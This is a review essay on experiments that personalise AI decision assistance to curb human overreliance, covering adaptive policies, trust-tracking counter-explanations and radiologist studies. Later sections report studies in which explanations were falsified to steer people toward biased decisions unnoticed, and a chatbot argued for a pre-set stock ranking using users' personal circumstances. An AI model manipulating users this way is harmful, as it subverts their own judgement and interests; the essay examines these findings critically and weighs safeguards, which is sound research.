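Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 experiment. The closest response is *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which cites it as one of the few attempts to adapt assistance to overreliers, but personalises to self-confidence instead. Its 159 participants predicted people's incomes with no AI, with AI-after or with assistance matched to whether they had been over- or underconfident in a practice phase. Both kinds of AI assistance made people more accurate than no AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing with the AI more, not to their judging its advice more critically. Only ordinary AI-after also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

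Their preliminary study classed 90.6% of its 128 participants as overconfident and under 1% as underconfident. If nine in ten users belong to the same group, a personalised policy gives almost everybody the same assistance, so it can hardly outperform a fixed policy designed for that group. Splitting participants into two equal groups, as Swaroop and colleagues did in their first experiment, avoids this problem but places many people near the dividing line.

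Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build on the earlier time-pressure study in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, which looks for signs of overreliance in how people use a computer. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to answer quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The chatbot gave them planted misinformation. People who overrelied more tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answer. Some asked it sceptical follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. Those who overrelied less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

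Such signals might let a system distinguish people who check advice from those who ignore it, without data on which recommendations were wrong. Liu and colleagues propose using the signals to trigger help only when someone seems to need it, but they didn't test such a system.

The most relevant comparison may come from a two-stage trial with loan officers, which Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) registered as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. The officers see simplified signals from an AI instead of its full prediction. In the first stage, every officer tries five versions of the signals, and the researchers use the results to set personal thresholds. In the second, they randomly assign officers to their personal thresholds, to one general threshold, or to whichever first-stage policy worked best on average. The trial compares personalisation with the best non-personalised policy, the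 comparison missing from the alien puzzles. An earlier experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong found that well-chosen signals can improve lending decisions even though they leave out information. The new trial was scheduled for May and June 2025, and the registration contains no results.

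## Experiments that adapt to motivation, skill or preference

A system can personalise its assistance without estimating overreliance. It can instead estimate how much a user likes to think, how well they know the subject, or which type of assistance has worked for them so far. These measures can capture what the overreliance rate leaves out, including the user's skill.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the alien puzzles, sorted users by skill and by Need for Cognition. This trait only weakly predicts overreliance, but it might still affect which assistance suits a person.

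### The exercise-prescription task

Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. An expert in kinesiology chose the right answers, and each answer depended on one of four concepts: exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition, or safety. In one question, Daniel is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set contains pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other contains running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is right because of Daniel's goal.

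A simulated AI recommended one set and gave a factual reason, such as that pilates helps with flexibility. When the AI was wrong, its reason was true but irrelevant, such as that running would let Daniel exercise as intensely as he can.

For each question, the system chose one of four types of assistance: No-AI, AI-before, the explanation without the recommendation, or a button that revealed both on demand. It made the choice from five facts:

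- whether the user is high or low in Need for Cognition, based on four questionnaire items
- which of the four concepts the question turns on
- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- whether the user has done well on earlier questions about the same concept, with a cut-off of 60%
- whether the user did well on three opening questions without help

The five facts combine into 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. Three describe the user, and two describe the case.

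### How the system learned its policies

The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who answered 24 questions with randomly chosen assistance and nine test questions without any. They then used Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, to estimate how valuable each type of assistance is in each state. The reward for one decision is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight λ sets how much learning matters compared with immediate accuracy. A user who gets the current question wrong but the later test right earns a reward of 0 when λ = 0, 0.5 when λ = 0.5, and 1 when λ = 1.

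The method keeps a value Q for each combination of state s and assistance a, and updates it after every decision:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q(s′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the state on the next question, and best Q(s′) is the highest value of any assistance in that state. The learning rate α controls the size of each step, and γ controls how much later rewards count.

In an invented example, the AI is wrong, the system uses AI-before, and the user accepts the bad advice but later passes the test on that concept. AI-before has a value of 0.50 in this state, and α is 0.1. For the accuracy policy, the researchers set λ and γ to 0, so the new value is

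0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0 − 0.50) = 0.45

For the learning policy, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99. If the best value in the next state is 0.60, the new value is

0.50 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50) ≈ 0.61

The same event makes AI-before look worse for accuracy and better for learning. After 200 passes through the data, the system picks the assistance with the highest value in each state.

With γ at 0, the accuracy policy, like the policy for the alien puzzles, does not account for how assistance affects the user's later behaviour. It is effectively a table of the assistance that produced the best average accuracy in each state.

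Those averages are noisy. The combinations of state and assistance had a mean of 12.7 answers and a median of nine. Only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so the combinations with wrong advice had about six answers each. No-AI had fewer because the researchers used it less often. With six answers, one lucky guess changes the average by 17 percentage points.

### Accuracy in the two trials

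The first trial compared the accuracy and learning policies with AI-before on every question. It had 316 participants, who each answered 21 questions on which a policy chose their assistance. The second trial had 964 participants, who each answered 15 such questions. It also tested explanations on every question, random assistance, and a combined policy with λ = 0.5. Participants assigned a learned policy got the version for their own level of Need for Cognition.

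| Accuracy with assistance | Trial 1, high Need for Cognition | Trial 1, low | Trial 2, high | Trial 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Learning policy | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| AI-before on every question | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Explanation on every question | – | – | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Random assistance | – | – | 0.68 | 0.68 |
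| AI alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The accuracy policy beat AI-before by 5 to 10 points in both trials and for both kinds of user. In the second trial, it also beat constant explanations and random assistance. These results are more consistent than those from the alien puzzles, where only overreliers gained.

Complementarity was less consistent. In the first trial, people high in Need for Cognition achieved it, scoring 0.75 against 0.59 for people alone and 0.71 for the AI (p = 0.006), while people low in the trait scored slightly below the AI. In the second trial, people low in the trait achieved it (p = 0.01), while those high in the trait scored only about 2 points above the AI. Averaged over both trials, both groups beat the AI by roughly 2 points, so there is little reason to think complementarity depends on motivation here.

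### Where the accuracy gain came from

As in the alien puzzles, the system had information on whether each recommendation was right. Buçinca and colleagues took this from the answer key and acknowledge that doing so is unrealistic. The information is an even bigger advantage here because there are only two sets of exercises, so the system could recommend the other set whenever the AI was wrong.

The accuracy policy used this knowledge mainly to hide bad advice. Each row of the table covers 16 states and shows in how many of them the policy chose each type of assistance.

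| User and AI recommendation | No-AI | On demand | Explanation only | AI-before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Need for Cognition, AI right | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Low Need for Cognition, AI right | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| High Need for Cognition, AI wrong | 13 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Low Need for Cognition, AI wrong | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

When the AI was right, the policies for people high and low in Need for Cognition were almost identical. When it was wrong, the policy for people high in Need for Cognition used No-AI in 13 of the 16 states, while the policy for people low in it used No-AI in six states and on-demand advice in another six.

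This difference is smaller than it looks. In the data used to learn the policies, people low in Need for Cognition opened on-demand advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it, so for the low group on-demand advice is close to No-AI. If all states were equally common and people opened bad advice as often as good advice, the two policies would protect people from wrong recommendations about equally well. Users low in the trait would see a wrong recommendation in the equivalent of 2.3 of the 16 states, and for users high in it, the figure would be 2 states.

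The button shows that one design can provide two different kinds of assistance in practice. If everyone got advice on demand, people who don't enjoy thinking hard would miss most of it, while people who do would see about half. A user's preference for looking at advice is also a poor guide to whether the advice would help, because that preference doesn't depend on whether the AI is right.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the two accuracy policies differed by more than chance by randomly assigning people to "high" and "low" groups 1,000 times and learning new policies each time. About 10% of these random splits produced policies that differed more than the real ones (p = .10), so the difference was not significant. With so little data per state, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but the result does not support the idea that motivation determines which assistance makes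 people most accurate.

The user's skill may still have mattered, because two of the five facts measured it. When the researchers removed both, the learned policies moved towards a simpler pattern of No-AI when the AI was wrong and AI-before when it was right. Nobody tested the simpler policies on people, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

Neither trial included a policy that adapted to the case but not to the user. No participant got the policy meant for the other level of Need for Cognition either, so the estimate made for the alien puzzles, of the effect of using one policy for everybody, can't be repeated here.

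The second trial still allows a rough estimate of how much hiding bad advice could have helped. Among people who got AI-before on every question, those high in Need for Cognition answered wrongly on 56% of the questions with bad advice, and those low in it on 59%. If they would have been right 59% of the time without advice, like the unaided people in the first trial, hiding all the bad advice would have raised overall accuracy by about 4 points for the high group and 5 for the low group. The accuracy policy's actual gains were 6 and 10 points, so hiding bad advice from everyone could account for roughly two-thirds of the high group's gain and half of the low group's. The rest may come from knowing the user, from using explanations without recommendations on some questions, or from chance.

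### Learning as a rival goal

An employer may want staff to get better at a task as well as make accurate decisions with AI help. These goals can conflict because hiding an AI's wrong recommendation also hides its explanation. The explanations here were always true, so a user could learn something about running even from one that didn't apply to Daniel.

The learning policies differed significantly between the two kinds of user (p = .002). For people low in Need for Cognition, the policy used explanations without recommendations in half the states, apparently because people had to work out the answer from the explanation. For people high in Need for Cognition, the policy chose AI-before most often. Whether the AI was right had no visible effect on either policy.

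The table shows participants' accuracy on the test questions they answered without help at the end, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

| Accuracy on the final test | Trial 1, high Need for Cognition | Trial 1, low | Trial 2, high | Trial 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Learning policy | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
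| AI-before on every question | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Explanation on every question | – | – | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Random assistance | – | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In the first trial, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = .02). But they learned about as much with ordinary AI-before, so the result may reflect the harm of hiding advice more than the benefit of the learning policy. The difference disappeared in the second trial. Motivation therefore shaped the policies for learning but had no clear effect on the policies for accuracy, and only the accuracy policies had a reliable benefit.

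Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second trial gave people too little to learn from, because it had fewer assisted questions. They also know of only one type of assistance that earlier research found to improve learning, an explanation without a recommendation. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the explanations covered facts about exercises, while the questions also required people to weigh goals against preferences.

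Better explanations may do more for learning than better targeting. Buçinca and colleagues cite their own 2025 study, in which contrastive explanations improved learning significantly more than conventional ones did. Contrastive explanations address misconceptions that people commonly have about a task, so a system can use them without knowing anything about the individual user.

In the second trial, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations than from AI-before (p = .04), but they also answered wrongly more often when the AI was wrong (76% compared with 59%). Each explanation praised one of the exercises, so people may have read it as a recommendation. This result fits poorly with the theory that people overrely because they don't think about the advice, since some of them seem to have thought about it, learned from it, and found a misleading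 reason convincing.

In the second trial, people high in Need for Cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with AI-before, random assistance or the learning policy, but their test scores did not differ significantly between policies. Asking people what helps them learn would therefore not have been a reliable way to choose a policy.

### Learning what works for each user

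Buçinca's group learned from earlier participants and placed each new user in a category. Bhatt and colleagues built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user and learns a separate policy for each one. They released the work in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2025.

Modiste treats the choice of assistance as a bandit problem. For each new question, it estimates how likely the user is to answer wrongly with each type of support. It usually picks the type with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more. After the user answers, it checks the answer and updates its estimates.

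The more successful of Modiste's two versions uses nearest neighbours. It looks up the user's answers to the most similar earlier questions and averages the errors for each type of support. Suppose a user has answered eight similar biology questions, getting three of four wrong alone and one of four wrong when shown a language model's answer. The estimated error rates are 75% and 25%, so Modiste shows the model's answer on the next biology question.

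Modiste learns directly from errors, so it doesn't have to identify whether a mistake came from overreliance, underreliance or ignorance. It can keep showing advice to someone who relies on it far too much but would do worse alone.

Unlike Buçinca's group, Bhatt and colleagues compared personalisation with a policy that varied by case but not by user. This "population-wide" policy took a majority vote among ten policies that Modiste had learned from earlier participants. They ran the comparison on two tasks with 80 people in total.

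In one task, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, with no support, an AI's prediction, or a summary of other people's votes. People made fewer errors over the last ten pictures with the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste than with any alternative, including the population-wide policy (p < 0.001).

The design of the task undermines this result as direct evidence for knowing the user. The researchers distorted every picture except those of birds, made the AI right only on deer and cats, and made the votes useful only on horses and frogs. The best policy for almost anyone was therefore to give no support for birds, the AI for deer and cats, and the votes for horses and frogs. A good policy that ignored who the user was would have followed the same rule. Modiste probably did better because it learned the rule better than a vote among ten noisy policies did. Each condition also had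 only five participants.

The other task allowed more variation between users. Fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, either alone or with answers from an early OpenAI language model. The model answered only 29% of the mathematics questions correctly, because the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy there, compared with 87% to 91% in the other three subjects.

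People did better with Modiste than alone (p < 0.01), but on average they were no more accurate than when they always saw the model's answer, and they did about as well as under the population-wide policy. Most people did better with the model. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions, especially from people who were good at mathematics. Hiding those answers from everyone would have given much of the same benefit, since they were little better than guesses.

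With Modiste, results varied less from person to person, particularly in the nearest-neighbour version. That could matter to an organisation that wants to avoid serving a few users very badly, even if the average doesn't change. But each condition had only ten people, so the finding needs a larger test.

The strongest support for Modiste comes from simulations. Bhatt and colleagues measured how far each policy's error rate was above the lowest possible rate for each simulated user. For simulated users whose best support varied by subject, the gap on the knowledge questions was 12 points when the model's answer was always shown, 12 with the population-wide policy and 5 with nearest neighbours. Personalisation made no difference for simulated users who did equally well with any support, as the theory predicts.

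These simulations probably exaggerate how much users differ. The researchers based the simulated users on ten real people and estimated each person's error rates from 60 answers. Those answers were split across four subjects and two types of support, so each rate is based on only seven or eight. Someone who was unlucky on a few biology questions became a simulated user who was always bad at biology, and a method that learns each user separately will do well with such users.

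Modiste also has to know the right answer soon after each decision, which is easier in training exercises than at work.

### Comparing the user's chances with the AI's

A low-confidence recommendation may still be worth following if the user is even less likely to be right. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated how likely the AI and the user each were to be right in each case. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

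The system used the AI's confidence score as its chance of being right. To estimate the user's chance, the researchers collected the user's decisions on a few cases and fitted a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that reproduces those decisions. The user could then correct the rules to match how they think. For each new case, the system applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often they gave the right result, giving more weight to more similar cases.

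Suppose the AI is 60% confident about a case, and the user's rules are right on only half of the similar cases. A system that uses only the AI's confidence might encourage the user to doubt the recommendation, but Ma's system would encourage them to accept it. If the user's rules were right on 80% of similar cases, Ma's system would encourage them to think for themselves, even if the AI were 70% confident.

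Ma and colleagues tested three ways of using estimates of how likely the user and the AI each were to be right. One displayed both estimates. The other two, Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation, changed how the system presented its advice. When the AI was more likely to be right, they made use of people's tendency to stick with the first answer they see, and when the user was more likely to be right, they prompted independent thought. In an experiment with 293 people, all three led to more appropriate reliance than designs based on the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and they also improved joint accuracy. Most ratings of the experience did not differ significantly.

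This experiment included a comparison that ignored differences between users, since the AI's confidence depends only on the case. But the improvement could come from identifying cases that are hard for nearly everyone, which a system could learn from average human performance, from identifying cases that are hard only for particular users, or both. To separate the two, a study would have to compare an estimate for each person with an estimate for the average person.

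Cau and Spano's 2025 follow-up experiment on self-confidence doesn't settle this, because its non-personalised AI assistance didn't adapt to differences between cases or between users.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, the system led to significantly better decisions than fixed ways of giving advice. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, it used one policy for all decision-makers, so the gain didn't come from knowing the individual user. The experiment didn't test a personalised policy, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

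Noti and Chen report that the selective advice also helped people learn, preserved the strengths they brought to the task, and made them respond better to the advice they did get. In their experiment, at least, there was no trade-off between accuracy and learning. People who see advice only when it is likely to help may get more practice at deciding alone and have better reason to listen when advice appears.

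The value-of-information rule that Giacchetta and colleagues published in 2026 develops the same idea and is also blind to the individual user.

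## Experiments that respond to a user's changing trust

Swaroop and colleagues' policy gives each user one label for the rest of the session. A system can instead track a user's trust from one decision to the next, and change the explanation or the pace when trust becomes very low or very high. The same person might then see an argument for the AI's answer on one question and an argument against it on a later one. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this approach in *Adjust for Trust*, presented at a conference in 2026.

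### Measuring trust after every decision

Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-choice school science questions. Doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients, using the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and everyone worked through 30 problems. Without AI, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

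Participants got AI-after on every problem, with the AI's confidence shown beside its answer. After learning each right answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, based on all the problems so far. The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a confidence score between 50% and 95% for each problem and making the AI right with that probability, so its confidence was accurate. This version was right 71% of the time. A second version, which only laypeople saw, was overconfident and was right 64% of the time.

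When people's initial answer differed from the AI's, their trust after the previous problem strongly predicted whether they would accept the AI's answer. Doctors with high trust switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

These percentages pool decisions from many people, so they don't measure how much any one person's trust changed. If some doctors always trusted the AI and others never did, the figures could look the same, and a fixed label for each doctor would work as well as tracking changes in their trust. Averaging by person gave similar trends, but in most conditions fewer than ten people made enough decisions at very low or very high trust to be included.

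### Changing the explanation or the pace

When trust was below 5, the system added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving reasons the answer might be wrong. In one case, a seven-year-old boy had a fever, a changed voice and pain around his right tonsil. The AI's answer, acute laryngitis, was correct, and the counter-explanation was that the location of the pain might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

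GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation, with instructions to be convincing whether or not it believed the argument. The type of explanation therefore did not indicate whether the AI was right. Users could benefit only by rethinking the problem or noticing a weak argument.

Showing counter-explanations when users' trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. Supporting explanations reduced underreliance when trust was low, and using both kinds in the same session combined the benefits.

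Showing counter-explanations on every problem, which doesn't require measuring trust, helped less than adapting them to trust. With the overconfident AI, it made people with high trust less accurate than they were with no counter-explanations. But adapting to trust also made counter-explanations rarer, and Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read them less closely when they always appear. Showing them equally rarely, at random or when the AI is unsure, might work just as well.

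The researchers also tested ten-second pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, people saw the AI's answer and had to consider it for ten seconds before making their final decision. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before its answer appeared, which had little benefit.

### Where the 20% improvement comes from

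The paper's abstract reports a 20% improvement in accuracy. This figure is the top of the 8–20% range for counter-explanations at high trust, and it covers only decisions where the user and the AI initially disagreed. The gains were smaller when disagreements at all levels of trust were counted together.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at 60%, a relative improvement of 20% would take it to 72%, while an improvement of 20 percentage points would take it to 80%. In a later experiment with exact figures, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and half of them got explanations adapted to their trust.

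| Trust before the decision | Measure | Ordinary advice | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Below 5 | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The gain over a whole session would be much smaller, about 2 points if people and the AI disagreed on four in ten questions and half of those disagreements came at low or high trust.

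Some of that gain may have come from adapting to the question rather than to the user's trust. Llama produced ten lines of reasoning per question, and the most common answer became its recommendation. When a user's trust was high, the system showed a line of reasoning that reached the other answer as the counter-explanation, if any of the ten did. Counter-explanations therefore appeared only when the model's answers varied, and a system can detect that uncertainty without measuring the user's trust.

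### Whether trust is a usable signal

Asking people to rate their trust 30 times could change how they behave. Srinivasan and Thomason checked this on the science questions by comparing people who rated their trust with people who didn't. Accuracy was 61.9% with ratings and 60.2% without, and overreliance was 34.8% with ratings and 37.2% without. The ratings had little effect on average, but they could still have affected how people responded to the explanations.

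Outside an experiment, few people would tolerate so many questions, so a system would have to estimate their trust instead. The researchers tried five methods of doing this, using 45 sessions to develop them and 30 to test them. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None of the methods was good at detecting very low or very high trust, which is when the system has to act. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of such moments detected with the share of detections that are correct, never exceeded 0.5 out of 1.

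Three of the methods estimated trust only from the AI's recent record. One raised its estimate after each correct answer and lowered it after each error, giving recent answers more weight. Two users who saw the same answers would get the same estimate, even if they had reacted differently. Like Modiste, these methods need quick feedback. A formula tuned on one task may also fail on another where errors are rarer or more serious.

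Reported trust has another weakness as a signal, because high trust can be justified. If the AI is right 71% of the time, about seven in ten counter-explanations argue against correct advice. Suppose users are right 67% of the time alone, and their errors on two-answer questions are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that, among the advice they first disagreed with, counter-explanations make them reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice. Accuracy then improves only if they reject less than about 8 points more of the right advice. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 2 points. Counter-explanations that helped in this experiment could therefore cause harmful underreliance with a better AI.

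Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot prototype that compares trust with how trustworthy the AI is:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

The system responds only when the user's trust is far above or below the AI's trustworthiness, so it would leave alone a user who has high trust in a very reliable AI. It estimates trust mostly from whether the user accepts the AI's answers, and partly from ratings. In 15 sessions, correcting the AI's output narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six observed cases. The estimate of trustworthiness was less satisfactory, because it started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and a human observer had to judge each event that changed it. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the system made decisions more accurate.

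### Choosing explanations with a model of behaviour

A system can also predict how an explanation will affect the user's decision without estimating their trust. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Text to Trust* for AI predictions of income and reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about a case, such as someone's education, might have affected the AI's prediction. In a first experiment with 284 people, showing the analyses all at once or one at a time in random order did not significantly improve accuracy.

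The researchers then used data from that experiment to train a model of how each analysis changes people's decisions. For every new case, the system chose a target decision by combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what a person would decide alone. It then showed the analysis it predicted would move the user most towards the target, updated its estimate after the user agreed or disagreed, and stopped when no remaining analysis was likely to help. If the target differed from the AI's recommendation, the system mostly chose analyses that contradicted the recommendation.

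In a second experiment with 844 people, this method reduced overreliance on both tasks compared with the AI's recommendation alone and with the other ways of showing the analyses. It also improved accuracy over most of the alternatives, but the paper reports no significant advantage over showing every analysis on the income task or showing none on the reoffending task. People also saw fewer analyses, about three per case on the income task compared with five when the analyses appeared in random order. When the researchers equalised the number shown in a further experiment, the selected analyses still produced better decisions.

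The system relied mostly on knowledge of the case. It used one model of behaviour per task for all users, and adapted to an individual only through their reactions to the analyses of the current case. Unlike the alternatives, it had an estimate of when the AI was likely to be wrong, so the experiment can't separate the value of that estimate from the value of following the user's reactions.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a similar model to steer people towards any target decision. Their explanations scored each fact about a case by how much it had contributed to the AI's prediction. Li and Yin trained the model on decisions by 272 people across four tasks, then replaced the real scores with invented ones that the model predicted would produce the target decision, while keeping the total consistent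 with the AI's recommendation.

The researchers first acted as an attacker. Their target decisions were "above $50,000" for every man and "below" for every woman on the income task, and "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one on the reoffending task. On both tasks, people who saw the invented scores made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary explanations, even though the AI's predictions were the same. The invented scores also significantly affected one measure of fairness when people judged whether texts were politically biased.

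When the goal was more accurate decisions, the same method improved accuracy on three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. People's ratings of usefulness, transparency and trust did not differ significantly between the invented explanations and ordinary ones in either case. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation, although similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

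### Matching assistance to personality

Attempts to match explanations or friction to lasting traits have been less successful. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) concludes that dividing people into high and low Need for Cognition may not capture differences in accuracy or mental effort when they use explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric risk assessment with 373 participants, in which three designs meant to make people think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The designs worked especially badly for participants low in Need for Cognition. Adding friction for people who dislike effortful thinking may therefore be a poor default.

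Results for Actively Open-minded Thinking also conflict. Overreliers scored lower on it in the larger alien-puzzle experiment. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, found that people with higher scores judged the AI's output less accurately (odds ratio 0.72, p < 0.001).

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the style of an explanation significantly changed how much people relied on the advice (p = 0.03) but not how accurate they were (p = 0.44). A system that tailored its style to each user could easily end up choosing whatever that user finds persuasive.

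### The manipulation objection

A system that can predict what will change a user's mind can be used to serve somebody else's interests. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) warns that personalisation can exploit individual vulnerabilities, and argues that making the final choice doesn't necessarily give people control. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to nudging people towards predetermined outcomes and proposes AI that asks questions to help them reach their own conclusions.

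Li and Yin's attack worked without any information about the individual, so avoiding personalisation would not remove the danger. But personal information can add to an AI's influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly attractive stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the person's own view. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income or household. Separately, it matched its manner of speaking to the personality of half the participants.

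Arguments tied to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking of the stocks from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings towards the AI's. Matching the arguments to people's personalities had no reliable effect. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed people's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, correctness or quality, so a system that monitored only reported trust, as in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, would not have detected this influence. The stocks had no correct order, so people who changed their ranking were not necessarily making a mistake.

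One reply is to tell users that the AI is modelling their trust, as Srinivasan and Thomason recommend. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough, because participants noticed that the advice was personalised and felt more influenced by it, but were still swayed. They learned only afterwards that the AI's ranking had been assigned in advance. Disclosing what a system is designed to achieve, which Rahman and colleagues also recommend, might protect people better than disclosing only that it personalises its advice.

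Another response, proposed by the same researchers, is to let people decide how the AI uses their information. This protects people who don't want personalised arguments. It is less suited to reducing overreliance, since the users who most need a pause or a counter-explanation may be the first to turn these off. Reminding people that the decision is theirs doesn't remove the AI's influence either, since the AI in the stock experiment did this regularly and still influenced them.

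Limiting what a system optimises addresses the problem more directly, because Li and Yin used the same method with different targets to make decisions easier for an attacker to exploit and to make them more accurate. Accuracy is a safer target than acceptance, because a system rewarded for acceptance could encourage people to depend on it. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people accepted more help from a language model when a model of the user determined its timing, but some began to wait for help and became frustrated when it didn't come.

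Even an accuracy target needs checking against real outcomes. Li, Zhu and colleagues point out that combining human and AI judgements helps less when the two make similar errors, as they may when the AI has learned from past human decisions. They recommend restricting access to data on users' behaviour and monitoring decisions for unusual patterns. Monitoring is more promising than relying on user complaints, because people rated real and invented explanations similarly.

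*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which discusses patient-support chatbots under the EU's AI Act, offers more specific limits. To count as a nudge rather than manipulation, a message should be optional, transparent, truthful and proportionate, avoid exploiting vulnerabilities, and serve the user's own goals. For example, a chatbot may remind a patient of their goal to walk every day, but it should not tell them that they are failing their family.

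By that standard, parts of Srinivasan and Thomason's design would need to change before anyone used it at work. The "thinking" message was untrue, because the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. The supporting explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The pause at high trust is easier to defend, since it favours neither answer and gives users time to apply what they already know.

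## Evidence from professional work and chatbot use

Few participants in these experiments had much relevant knowledge, since the task of treating aliens was new to everyone. Professionals know their field, and they may work with the same AI for years. If its advice makes some of them more accurate and others less, a hospital could improve overall accuracy just by choosing who sees it.

### How much radiologists differ

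An experiment published in 2024 measured how an AI's predictions affected the accuracy of 140 radiologists, using chest X-rays from 324 patients. Most of the radiologists read 30 cases with the predictions on the screen and 30 without. For each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, they gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated the error as its distance from a reference value. The AI's effect on each radiologist is their average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number is an improvement.

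The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. Their errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the variation in effects is due to chance, so the researchers also adjusted the individual estimates towards the average. After this correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

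Showing the AI to every radiologist reduces the average error by about 0.06 points, and showing it only to the half who benefit reduces it by about 0.24. Personalisation could therefore reduce the error by roughly another 0.18 points at most. That is a small gain, and to get it a hospital would have to know in advance which half each radiologist belongs to.

The researchers found no good way to predict how much a radiologist would benefit from AI. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools didn't predict it, although some previous studies had linked experience to the benefit. When the researchers combined the three, the radiologists they expected to benefit less benefited slightly more (0.09 points against 0.07, not a significant difference). Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually also more accurate with it, but they didn't gain reliably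 more or less from it than their colleagues.

The researchers suggest testing how each radiologist responds to the AI on a representative set of cases before deciding whether to give them access to it. This would directly measure how much the AI helps each radiologist, which is more useful for personalisation than an overreliance rate. The test might need many cases, though, because the estimates for individual radiologists were still noisy after 60.

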